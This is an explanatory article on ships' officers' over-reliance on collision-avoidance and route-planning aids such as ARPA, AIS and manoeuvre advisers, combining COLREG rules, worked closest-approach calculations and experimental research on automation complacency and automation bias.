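# Over-reliance on collision-avoidance and route-planning aids: automation complacency and the training of navigators

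## What do the aids tell a navigator, and what is left to judge?

Over-reliance on navigational aids is the tendency of ships' officers to depend on collision-avoidance and route-planning software more than its accuracy warrants. Such software is a decision aid, meaning that it assesses a situation or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person. On a merchant ship, that person is normally the officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation on the bridge for a few hours at a time. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) hold the owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting any precaution that good seamanship requires, and make no exception for bad advice from a machine.

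The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set its first standard for aids that calculate collision risk in 1979. Newer software also recommends the manoeuvre. According to Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, IMO counts a crewed ship with such decision support as the first of four degrees of autonomy. Yet in July 2025 the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch saw no sign that significant collisions between merchant ships were becoming rarer, according to Laursen (2026), in *Tech Talk*, a trade-press article. The Branch added that people are poor at monitoring, and that some are reluctant to use the functions that would alert them.

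### One watch, device by device

An officer comes on duty at midnight on a large cargo ship, in clear weather, with a dozen other vessels in range. Some of the bridge equipment only detects those vessels, some assesses the danger they pose, some recommends what to do about it, and some can turn the ship.

Radar detects objects by sending out pulses and timing the echoes, which gives the objects' range and bearing. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which covers sets installed since July 2008, requires bearings accurate to within 1° and ranges to within 30 metres or 1% of the range scale in use, whichever is greater. The standards require radar to show two ships at the same range as separate objects only if they are at least 2.5° apart, which at 6 nautical miles is about a quarter of a mile. Rain and waves also return echoes. In *MGN 369*, its guidance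 on navigating in poor visibility, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency reminds officers that radar will miss some vessels, especially yachts and other small craft.

The automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) follows an echo over successive sweeps of the radar, works out the other ship's course and speed, and predicts the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time until the ships reach it (TCPA). Officers once did this with a pencil, and IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) still requires tracking to be no less reliable than plotting by hand. On ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and over, IMO requires equipment that can track at least 40 vessels, called targets, at once. The tracker can lose its target. When two echoes pass close together, it can also jump from one to the other and show normal-looking figures for the wrong ship, an error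 that IMO's *Resolution A.422(XI)*, the 1979 standard, already called "target swap".

With the automatic identification system (AIS), each ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by radio, and receivers nearby plot them. AIS can show a change of course at once, whereas ARPA needs several sweeps to work it out. But AIS data are only as good as what the other ship transmits, as the ship insurer West P&I stresses in *AIS Assisted Collisions*. Fishing boats, leisure craft and warships may not carry AIS, and a master may switch it off. A manufacturer's manual page, *Not all ships carry AIS*, tells the officer of the watch to expect an incomplete picture.

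Camera-based lookout systems are meant to fill part of that gap, since a camera needs neither a radio signal nor a strong radar echo. Wärtsilä Voyage's *Enabling Shipping Operations of the Future*, a company presentation from 2021, describes cameras that see all round and measure distance, software trained to recognise objects and hazards, and a display that lays the results over the live view. Other makers combine cameras with radar and AIS, so one sensor may catch what another misses. But a human lookout does more than report objects. Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant whom Laursen quotes, points out that a bridge team shares an understanding of the passage plan, the weather and the traffic ahead, and that a lookout may step in when the officer is distracted. Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which develops electronic lookouts, expects them to be most useful when little is changing, as on the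 open sea in good weather.

The electronic chart system (ECDIS) plots the ship's position on a chart, shows the planned route, and warns when the ship is heading for water shallower than a depth the officer has entered. A route optimiser may have proposed the planned route after searching for one that minimises a combination of fuel use, time and risk. Wärtsilä, a Finnish equipment maker, markets voyage planning, voyage optimisation and collision avoidance as parts of one integrated bridge system.

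ARPA shows the officer that a ship will pass too close, but the officer still has to work out how to avoid it. Larger ships must have a trial-manoeuvre function, in which the officer enters a new course or speed and the display shows its predicted effect on every tracked ship. A manoeuvre adviser automates this search. Wärtsilä explains in *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation* that, with more processing power, software can try all possible manoeuvres and pick the best one. Its product is Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM). In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) give a detailed outside account of AIM, which they installed in a bridge simulator at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and gave to 19 Swedish navigators.

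AIM uses the tracked ships, the chart, the planned route and the ship's own turning and stopping ability, and assumes that every other ship will keep its course and speed. The officer sets three values: a CPA limit for how far to stay from other ships, a TCPA limit for how early a suggestion appears, and an "action time" for the shortest delay before the manoeuvre starts. In the simulator these were 0.5 miles, 24 minutes and 2 minutes. A longer TCPA limit produces an earlier and gentler turn. Once a ship falls inside the CPA and TCPA limits, AIM marks it in red and draws a suggested track within a couple of minutes. The officer can see alternatives with one click and use a "play ahead" function to run the manoeuvre forward on the screen. If no manoeuvre satisfies the CPA limit, AIM lowers the limit and notifies the officer. If the officer does nothing, new suggestions keep appearing, and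 they may be quite different from the first.

Wärtsilä did not disclose how AIM ranks its options, but *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) shows the general method, using a planner whose design is public. The planner generates candidate tracks by adding offsets to the autopilot's course and speed, and predicts where the other ships will go. It then adds up each candidate's penalties for collision risk, COLREG violations, departure from the planned course and speed, and change from the previous command. The planner proposes the candidate with the lowest total, and the supervisor either approves it or overrides it by taking control. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that the planner knew the other vessels' positions perfectly, which no planner at sea does.

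Language models are now being tried in this layer too. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes an experimental adviser that turns CPA and TCPA figures into sentences. In one simulated case, a ship was being overtaken from astern at 0.43 miles, with a CPA of 0.428 miles in 6.6 minutes. The adviser's text included the phrase "an imminent danger of collision" and an instruction to turn left to a heading of 348°. By those figures, however, the gap would shrink by a dozen metres at most. The ships were uncomfortably close, but the figures did not justify such urgent wording, and an officer in a hurry will read the wording rather than check the figures.

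If the autopilot is steering the ship along a track, the officer only has to accept AIM's suggestion. The new track then replaces the old one, and the autopilot makes the turn. The officer normally still has to change speed by hand.

### From two measurements to a confident answer

Nearly all of this rests on one piece of geometry. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the position of the other ship relative to own ship and $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity relative to own ship. If both ships hold course and speed, then

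$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \text{CPA} = |\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,\text{TCPA}|.$$

*Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent form. A negative TCPA means the closest approach has already passed.

Suppose own ship steers north at 12 knots. Another ship is 6 miles away on a bearing of 045°, steering west at 12 knots. With east and north positive, $\mathbf{r}$ is (4.24, 4.24) miles and $\mathbf{v}$ is (−12, −12) knots. TCPA is 0.354 hours, or about 21 minutes, and CPA is zero, so the ships are on course to collide.

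Suppose the other ship is really making 10 knots, not 12. The figure of 12 may come from a faulty sensor on that ship, broadcast over AIS, or the ship may have just slowed down while ARPA is still averaging over older sweeps. With $\mathbf{v}$ at (−10, −12), TCPA is about 23 minutes and CPA about 0.54 miles, with own ship passing ahead. A two-knot error in one input has therefore made the display predict a collision when the ships would pass just outside the 0.5-mile limit of the Gothenburg trials. The reverse error is worse, because if the display has 10 knots and the true speed is 12, the officer sees a CPA of 0.54 miles, no alarm sounds, and the ships collide.

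A manoeuvre adviser carries the error into the turn it recommends. If it uses the incorrect 12 knots to find the smallest turn to starboard that meets a 0.5-mile CPA limit, it recommends about 10°. The table gives the CPA for that turn and for a larger one, assuming each turn is instantaneous.

| Own ship's action | CPA if the other ship makes 12 knots | CPA if it makes 10 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course | 0 | 0.54 miles, passing ahead |
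| Turns 10° to starboard | 0.52 miles, passing astern | 0.07 miles, passing astern |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 1.55 miles, passing astern | 1.25 miles, passing astern |

At a true speed of 10 knots, the recommended turn brings a ship that would have passed half a mile clear to within about 125 metres, less than the length of many cargo ships. The screen would look normal, with a drawn track and a predicted CPA, given to two decimals, that satisfies the limit. The 30° turn is safe at either speed.

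The officer can take compass bearings to check the display without relying on its speed figure. On a collision course the bearing stays at 045°. If the other ship makes 10 knots, the bearing drifts slowly. After three minutes it has changed by less than the 1° error that IMO allows in a radar, and after ten minutes, when nearly half the available time has gone, it has changed by about 4°.

The CPA figure also does not show on which side the ships will pass, as Dietrich and colleagues note. It measures only how near they will come, and passing ahead of another ship is very different from passing astern. Dietrich and colleagues also show that separate error margins for CPA and TCPA do not solve the problem of uncertain inputs, because the two quantities depend on each other and separate margins do not show which values occur together.

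### What the regulations leave open

Three COLREG rules govern how officers may use these aids. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026) contains the current text. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions, so that the officer can fully appraise the situation. An officer breaks this rule by ignoring a working radar or by watching only the radar.

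Rule 7 covers how an officer decides whether a risk of collision exists. The officer must again use every appropriate means, including systematic plotting of radar targets, and must not draw conclusions from scanty information, especially scanty radar information. A risk is deemed to exist if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. There may be a risk even when the bearing does change, particularly if the other vessel is large, is part of a tow or is at close range. If there is any doubt, the officer must assume that a risk exists.

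Rule 8 requires avoiding action to be positive, seamanlike and taken in ample time. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship's officers to notice by eye or on radar and understand, which rules out a string of small alterations. The action must lead to a safe passing distance without creating a new close encounter, and the officer must check that it is working until the other ship is past and clear. As the table shows, a clearly visible turn also leaves more margin for bad data than one just large enough to meet a limit.

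Rules 5 and 7 have not changed since 1972, according to the list of amendments in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Navigation Safety* (2016), and they give no numbers for their key words. What counts as a "safe distance" varies with the waters. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of 600,000 encounters in which ships off the Danish island of Anholt kept about a mile clear ahead and astern and 0.4 miles to each side, while ships in the narrow Sound between Denmark and Sweden kept about 0.3 miles all round. Another study they cite, of traffic off Norway, found that ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before closest approach, with a wide spread. Software needs one number for each of these, so whoever enters it makes a judgement on the officer's behalf.

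Classifying an encounter also takes judgement. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996* reproduces the rules for ships in sight of one another. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the ship it overtakes. Two power-driven ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. When two cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids passing ahead. The other stands on, meaning that it keeps its course and speed unless the give-way ship fails to act. In the worked case own ship must therefore give way, and a predicted pass half a mile ahead is a poor reason to keep its course and speed. But the rules define a head-on meeting as one on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses". The monitoring software in *Staying on Spec* (2026) turns "nearly" into a sector 10° either side of the bow.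 That is reasonable, though the officer of a ship at 11° might still consider the meeting head-on.

The rules are much harder to apply to several ships at once because, as *Staying on Spec* notes, they always specify an encounter between two vessels. An officer may have to stand on for one ship and give way to another at the same moment, and no rule ranks the two duties, so software needs its own way to rank them. The simple system in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) flags a ship as a threat if the range is closing and the closest approach will occur within a set time and inside a set radius. With several threats, it computes a risk score for each and gives priority to the highest. AIM looks for a manoeuvre that clears every ship inside its limits, but where the two duties conflict, it sets aside the duty to stand on.

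The Gothenburg trials used three scenarios, each with three ships, and they show where officers and software disagree. In one, a ship was overtaking a second vessel 2.9 miles away and meeting a third head-on at 12.3 miles. AIM treated the overtaken ship as the main concern, while many of the navigators worried about the oncoming one. AIM proposed a turn to port, away from land and traffic, which only one navigator had considered. At that distance the turn is defensible, because the British notice points out that mariners may act early, before the rules for ships in sight of one another begin to apply. It becomes dangerous if the oncoming ship later makes the standard turn to starboard, into the same water. In an English judgment, Mr Justice Bryan (2025) described how the bulk carriers *Kiveli* and *Afina I* collided off Greece in 2021 as one turned to port and the other to starboard.

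Weber and colleagues found a fair amount of agreement between the navigators and AIM. Before each run the navigators wrote down their plans, and in 44 of 56 cases they had picked the same ship as AIM to manoeuvre for. In 40 of 55 cases the planned manoeuvre resembled AIM's first suggestion, although the researchers counted a later and larger version of the same turn as a match. But the navigators' expectations of what another ship would do were wrong in 42 of 109 cases. So people are also bad at the part of the task that AIM handles by assuming straight lines, and an officer who overrides the software because they feel sure of what the other ship will do has weak grounds for it. The officer can, however, keep watching and allow for more than one outcome, which a straight-line forecast cannot do.

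### Words for depending too much

Automation researchers describe two ways this division of work can fail. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible errors warrant, and so missing its failures. For example, an officer compares radar with AIS on every watch for a year, always finds them in agreement and stops comparing, then doesn't notice when the tracker swaps two targets. Automation bias means giving automated advice too much weight against other available evidence. For example, an officer checks the compass bearing of a crossing ship and finds that it has stayed at 045° for ten minutes, but still trusts the display, which shows a CPA of 0.54 miles.

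The resulting mistakes take two forms. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. For example, a yacht without AIS returns a radar echo too weak to raise an alarm, and the ship holds its course towards it. A commission error is an action taken on wrong advice, such as the 10° turn in the worked example.

Compliance is doing what the aid recommends when it issues a warning or suggestion, as when an officer follows the track drawn by the adviser. Reliance is taking the aid's silence to mean that all is well, as when an officer turns to paperwork because no alarm has sounded. Both can be sensible. Whether either is excessive depends on aid reliability, the share of cases in which the aid is right, and an aid may justify one but not the other. A camera system that almost never raises a false alarm may still miss many small boats at night, so the officer would be right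 to respond to each warning but wrong to relax between them. West P&I states that an officer cannot use AIS to rule out a risk of collision.

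## Why do people check a reliable aid less?

Checking an aid takes attention that an officer on a busy watch also needs for other tasks, such as answering the radio, plotting the ship's position and preparing for a pilot who is due to board in an hour. Neglecting any of these soon has visible consequences, but skipping a comparison of radar with AIS does not, so the officer starts to skip a few. If the tracker then makes an error with a ship that passes well clear, the officer doesn't notice. As far as the officer knows, the aid still has a perfect record, which makes the next comparison seem even less worthwhile.

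Some arithmetic shows how far the impression can drift from the facts. Let $r$ be the aid's reliability and $d$ the share of its errors that the user notices. To that user, the aid seems to be right in a share

$$1 - d(1-r)$$

of cases. An aid that is right 90% of the time looks 95% reliable to someone who notices half of its errors, and 98% reliable to someone who notices one in five. Checking less lowers $d$, and the aid then looks better than before.

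Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops. In one, correct advice leads people to trust the aid more and check it less, and the effort they save reinforces the habit as long as nothing goes wrong. In the other, noticing an error lowers trust and increases checking, and this effect is much stronger. Checking less can be a sensible use of limited attention, but it also hides the errors that would lead people to check more. Experiments support some steps of this account much better than others.

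### Three tasks and four dials

"Complacency" began as a label for pilots' behaviour in incident reports, which made it hard to separate from hindsight. A team at the Catholic University of America in Washington set out to measure its effects. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the experiment, in which 24 adults aged 19 to 43 did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target in the middle of a window, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four dials for pointers that drifted off centre.

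The participants always did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand. Software monitored the dials and corrected most of the faults. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and that catching the faults it missed was part of the job.

Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. In the constant-reliability group, the software caught the same number in each block, 14 for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 between blocks. After the fourth block, participants in the variable group were catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. The constant group's detection rate stayed low, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant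 in every block after the first. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant group's detection rate then rose but remained below the variable group's.

The two groups had been equally good at spotting faults by hand during practice, and they did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group's advantage did not come from neglecting the other work. More surprisingly, within the constant group, participants whose software missed seven faults in sixteen did no better or worse than those whose software missed two. Steady performance lowered checking, but the level of reliability within this range made no measurable difference, although the groups were small enough that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it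 and that routine then hardens this view, which doesn't happen when the device's performance keeps changing.

The published paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), describes two experiments with 40 participants in all. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the dials was the only task, people detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The participants were therefore able to monitor the software, but failed to do so when two other tasks competed for their attention.

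### One explanation for two errors

Researchers had mostly studied complacency, in people who monitor a running system, separately from automation bias, in people who receive advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and traced both problems to attention. In their account, how much attention a person gives to the aid's work and the raw information behind it depends on the person's disposition, the situation (above all the workload) and the properties of the aid. A lack of attention has no visible effect until the aid is wrong. The person then misses a problem the aid didn't flag (an omission error) or follows its wrong recommendation (a commission error).

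This account competes with a simpler one, that people follow machines because they think machines are more likely to be right. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report evidence that helps show when each explanation applies. In early experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, all the relevant data were easy to see, and a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice. In later work the link was weak. Skitka's group concluded that when information is harder to obtain, attention and effort matter more than beliefs about the machine's authority.

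Manzey and colleagues also found that people checked less when checking took more effort. Their participants used a diagnostic aid and could verify some diagnoses by opening two readings and others by opening three or four. The hardest to verify also required test adjustments to the system. Participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the easiest diagnoses and 91.1% for the hardest. Those with the most automated aid skipped the most steps on the hard diagnoses, mainly the test adjustments. Independent checks at sea are often laborious too. In the earlier crossing example, an officer had to take compass bearings for about ten minutes to see that the display showed the wrong speed for the other ship.

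Automation bias can occur even without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces. Complacency in monitoring seems to require divided attention, but a person with nothing else to do may still accept a machine's answer because working out their own is harder.

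### What happens at the first failure

In the best-known demonstration, described in *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put pilots in a simulator with an engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots followed the advice, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The error rate was three times as high with the automated checklist, but the situation was confusing even without it, so the automated checklist doesn't account for every wrong shutdown.

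Researchers study such errors under tighter control by giving people a run of correct advice and then one piece of wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues tested 56 engineering students this way as they supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something failed, an alarm came on and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three had an aid that diagnosed the fault. One version only gave the diagnosis, another also listed what to do, and the third carried out the actions once the student agreed.

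Students correctly identified between 81% and 87% of faults by hand in the first block, and nearly 100% with an aid. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one at the end of the fourth 40-minute block. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 ordered the wrong repair, while 13 of the 14 who faced the same fault without one got it right. The researchers had warned the students during training that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis.

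The aid's level of automation made no significant difference to this error. Of the 14 students in each group, five followed the wrong diagnosis from the most automated version, six from the least automated, and seven from the one in between. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out an effect, and studies with other tasks suggest there is one. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots flew through simulated icing. Pilots made worse decisions with an inaccurate aid than with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. On a ship, a manoeuvre adviser roughly corresponds to the first kind of aid and ARPA to the second.

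An aid can also fail by giving no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared this failure with wrong advice. Participants ran a simulated process-control plant, and those with a decision aid first had several trials in which it worked perfectly. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Both groups became slower and less accurate, but accuracy fell much more in the group with wrong advice, while the group without advice mainly took longer.

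One plausible reason is that users can see when an answer is missing and must find their own, whereas a wrong answer leads them to stop looking. If AIM, the manoeuvre adviser in the Gothenburg trials, drew no track around a ship already marked in red, the officer would still know that a turn was needed. But the automation in the Washington experiment also failed by staying silent, and people in the constant-reliability group overlooked most of the pointers it missed. Those failures were hard to recognise because a green light stayed on and nothing else indicated a problem. The finding by Wickens and colleagues is therefore good evidence about an adviser that stops advising, but weaker evidence about an alarm that never sounds, since an officer who relies on the alarm may not know that there is anything to decide.

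People who have already seen an aid fail are much less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues ran another experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave everyone one at the end. Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure, 9 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Both groups had received the warning in the instructions, but it did less to prevent this mistake than experiencing one failure.

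The size of the first-failure effect is much less certain than its existence. The studies that Manzey and colleagues report all used the same life-support simulation, yet the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about a fifth to three quarters. None of those percentages is a reliable estimate for a ship's bridge.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Many of the students in Manzey's laboratory who made commission errors had checked the aid's diagnosis first. The software logged every reading they opened, and of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis, and the students had passed a test on how to interpret them.

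While the aid was right, students who would later catch its error spent as long on each reading as students who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error spent much longer on each reading, evidently because something did not fit. The others kept to their usual pace, as though the readings were normal.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and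 he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. The students had kept making the check as a routine after they stopped using it to find anything out. The three students may instead have registered the low flow and then misremembered it to match the decision they had just made. Four people are too few to rule that out, though the unchanged pace of the students in the first experiment favours the explanation based on attention. Trained pilots did something similar in a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), which Manzey and colleagues cite. The pilots looked at the indicator for the autopilot's current mode and still acted as if the autopilot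 were in a different one.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people follow an aid without consulting available contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. The students who looked without seeing fit neither description well, because they consulted the evidence but did not take it in. On a bridge, such an officer might take two compass bearings of a crossing ship, write down the same figure twice and return to the display without registering the risk of collision, even though the log would show a proper check.

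### Learning how often an aid is right

The second experiment also tested the first half of the feedback loop, in which trust slowly grows and checking declines. Trust changed as expected. Students who saw no failure rated the aid as increasingly trustworthy over the first three half-hour blocks. Those who saw a failure at the start lost trust sharply, regained it over about 20 correct diagnoses, and never rated the aid as highly as the others.

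Students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and kept this up throughout the session, even as their trust recovered. The others opened 92.0%, with no significant decline over time. Six of 22 students followed the final, wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20, so a longer run of correct advice did not make this error more likely. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but they still opened nearly all the essential ones.

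The experiments show clearly that people check an aid more after noticing an error, but much less clearly that they check it less after each further success. That decline may take longer to appear than a laboratory study can last. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years in real work, whereas their participants had a few hours. The results are also a reason not to infer an officer's behaviour from the trust the officer reports. According to slides from a 2021 presentation to the National Academies in the United States, trust is an attitude, dependence is a behaviour, and the correlation between them is often low.

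*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from 240 students in three experiments. The students classified vessels on a chart with the help of an automated adviser. After each vessel, they saw whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next piece would be. The adviser's true reliability changed without warning during the task, in one condition from 90% to 30% and back. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true reliability and did not fully reach it. The most recent outcome had a large influence on each estimate.

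One of the models that Strickland and colleagues fitted to these estimates, the delta rule, shows how both things can happen. If $R$ is the current estimate and $x$ is 1 when the aid was right and 0 when it was wrong, the new estimate is

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + \alpha\,(x - R),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and an estimate of 0.90. One error lowers the estimate to 0.81, and six correct answers bring it back to about 0.90. Someone who instead gave equal weight to a hundred past cases, 90 of them correct, would go down only to 0.89 after the same error. Recent events therefore count for a lot under the delta rule, but it still takes many cases to adjust to a lasting change.

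The lag is most dangerous for an officer when conditions deteriorate. A tracker that has worked well on a calm crossing may begin to lose targets in heavy rain, but the officer's estimate of its reliability will persist for a while. Unlike officers, the students also learned the correct answer every time. At sea, a wrong prediction about a ship that passes clear usually goes unnoticed. The officer then counts it as a success, so the estimate can rise while the aid is getting worse.

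### Boredom, tiredness and too much work

An officer may miss a warning sign because of fatigue rather than complacency, but fatigue can also harm tasks that involve no automation. Vigilance, the ability to sustain attention, also declines over a long spell of monitoring, whether or not the person trusts the equipment. Complacency is more selective. A general loss of alertness would not explain the results in Washington, where participants overlooked the dials but handled the joystick and fuel pumps as well as anyone, and where detection in the variable-reliability group rose as the session went on.

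People may also check less when they have too little to do. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls, leaving less available when trouble comes. This cannot explain the 1993 results, where people missed failures when they were busy and caught them when monitoring was their only task. But it may better describe an officer alone on the bridge in mid-ocean, with the autopilot steering and no ship in sight. The two explanations call for opposite remedies, since taking work away from the officer might restore checking in a crowded strait but would make the underload worse in mid-ocean.

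At the other extreme, an officer may have no time to check at all. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count an error caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, because the person had no real opportunity to use the contrary evidence.

Eye movements may help to separate these states. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 volunteers to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each change it made to speed, heading, altitude or flaps was correct. The wait before each change ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers used long waits to produce disengagement, in which people put less effort into the task, and time spent on the task to reduce vigilance. They analysed spontaneous eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when nothing on the screen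 required attention.

People reacted more slowly after long waits. They also looked around the screen less, both after long waits and late in the session, so reduced scanning alone could not distinguish disengagement from declining vigilance. The detailed pattern of fixations, rapid eye movements, blinks and eyelid opening could distinguish them, and some of these measures predicted slow reactions better than chance. The sample was small, and the experiment did not vary the autopilot's reliability. A camera that detects disengagement would still not show whether trust in the aid had caused it.

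### Experts are not immune

Much of the detailed evidence comes from students, who had used their aid for only a few hours and had nothing at stake, but professionals make the same basic errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The engine-fire and icing experiments used pilots. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) also studied pilots, who flew airline scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

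Experience can make some errors less likely and others more likely. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than the less experienced ones. In a 2023 study of mammogram reading by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice from software reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, but the less experienced were more likely to follow it. Experts can recognise when advice makes no sense, which helps them avoid commission errors. But they have also spent years with equipment that rarely failed, which can lead them to check it less, and their knowledge doesn't prevent omission errors when they aren't looking at the instruments.

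Other findings come from narrower samples. The link between steady reliability and poor monitoring comes from adults who had practised the simulation for ten minutes. The counts of people who looked without seeing come from engineering students, as does the evidence that one early failure protects against the next. The vessel-classification task is the closest of these experiments to a navigator's work, but its participants were undergraduates earning course credit.

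## When does relying on an aid become relying on it too much?

Checking an aid less as it proves reliable can be right. An officer who worked out every closest point of approach by hand would have no time to keep a visual lookout. To call someone's reliance excessive, we need a standard that doesn't depend on how the voyage turned out. The simplest is to compare the time and attention a check takes with the loss it is expected to prevent.

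Suppose software recommends a manoeuvre, and the officer can either follow it at once or check it first. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ the share of wrong advice that a check would catch, and $L$ the average loss when wrong advice goes uncaught, including cases where no harm follows. If one uncaught error in ten leads to a \$50 million collision and the other nine do no harm, $L$ is \$5 million. The check takes time and attention worth $c$. It can also lead the officer to reject good advice, which happens with probability $f$ and results in a loss of $R$ from the needless detour or worse manoeuvre.

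Without a check, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, it is $c + p(1-d)L + (1-p)fR$. Checking therefore pays when

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,R.$$

In a hypothetical case, a check costs \$20 and catches 80% of errors, an uncaught error costs \$5 million on average, and the officer wrongly rejects 2% of good advice at \$10,000 a time. If $p$ is the probability that a piece of advice is wrong, a check prevents an average loss of \$4 million times $p$ and costs about \$220, including wrong rejections. Checking therefore saves money on average if more than about 1 in 18,000 pieces of advice are wrong.

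Only \$20 of that \$220 is the officer's time. The other \$200 comes from the risk of rejecting good advice, so a more accurate check would be worth more than a quicker one. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the hypothetical case | Checking pays until errors are rarer than about |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 18,000 |
| The officer never rejects good advice | 1 in 200,000 |
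| A check costs \$2,000, because the officer is needed elsewhere | 1 in 1,800 |
| A check catches only 10% of errors | 1 in 2,300 |
| An uncaught error costs \$50,000 on average | 1 in 180 |

Checking an aid takes attention that the officer could use for something else. This matters little on a quiet watch, but in a crowded strait it might mean that nobody sees a fishing boat. A check may also catch few errors. For example, an officer who compares a recommended turn with the same radar tracks that the software used has not tested whether those tracks are accurate.

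Rule 7 of the COLREGs requires vessels to use every appropriate means to judge the risk of collision. It does not explicitly allow for the time or effort this takes, although the word "appropriate" leaves some room for judgement.

### A clean record proves little

Officers don't know $p$ and have to estimate it, usually from their own experience. Suppose an adviser is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations. In the hypothetical case, each check then prevents an expected loss of \$4,000 for \$220, so the officer should check every time. But an officer who follows 500 recommendations has a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) of never encountering an error. If the officer would notice only one error in five, the chance of noticing none rises to 90%, so most officers with that much experience could truthfully say they had never known the adviser to be wrong.

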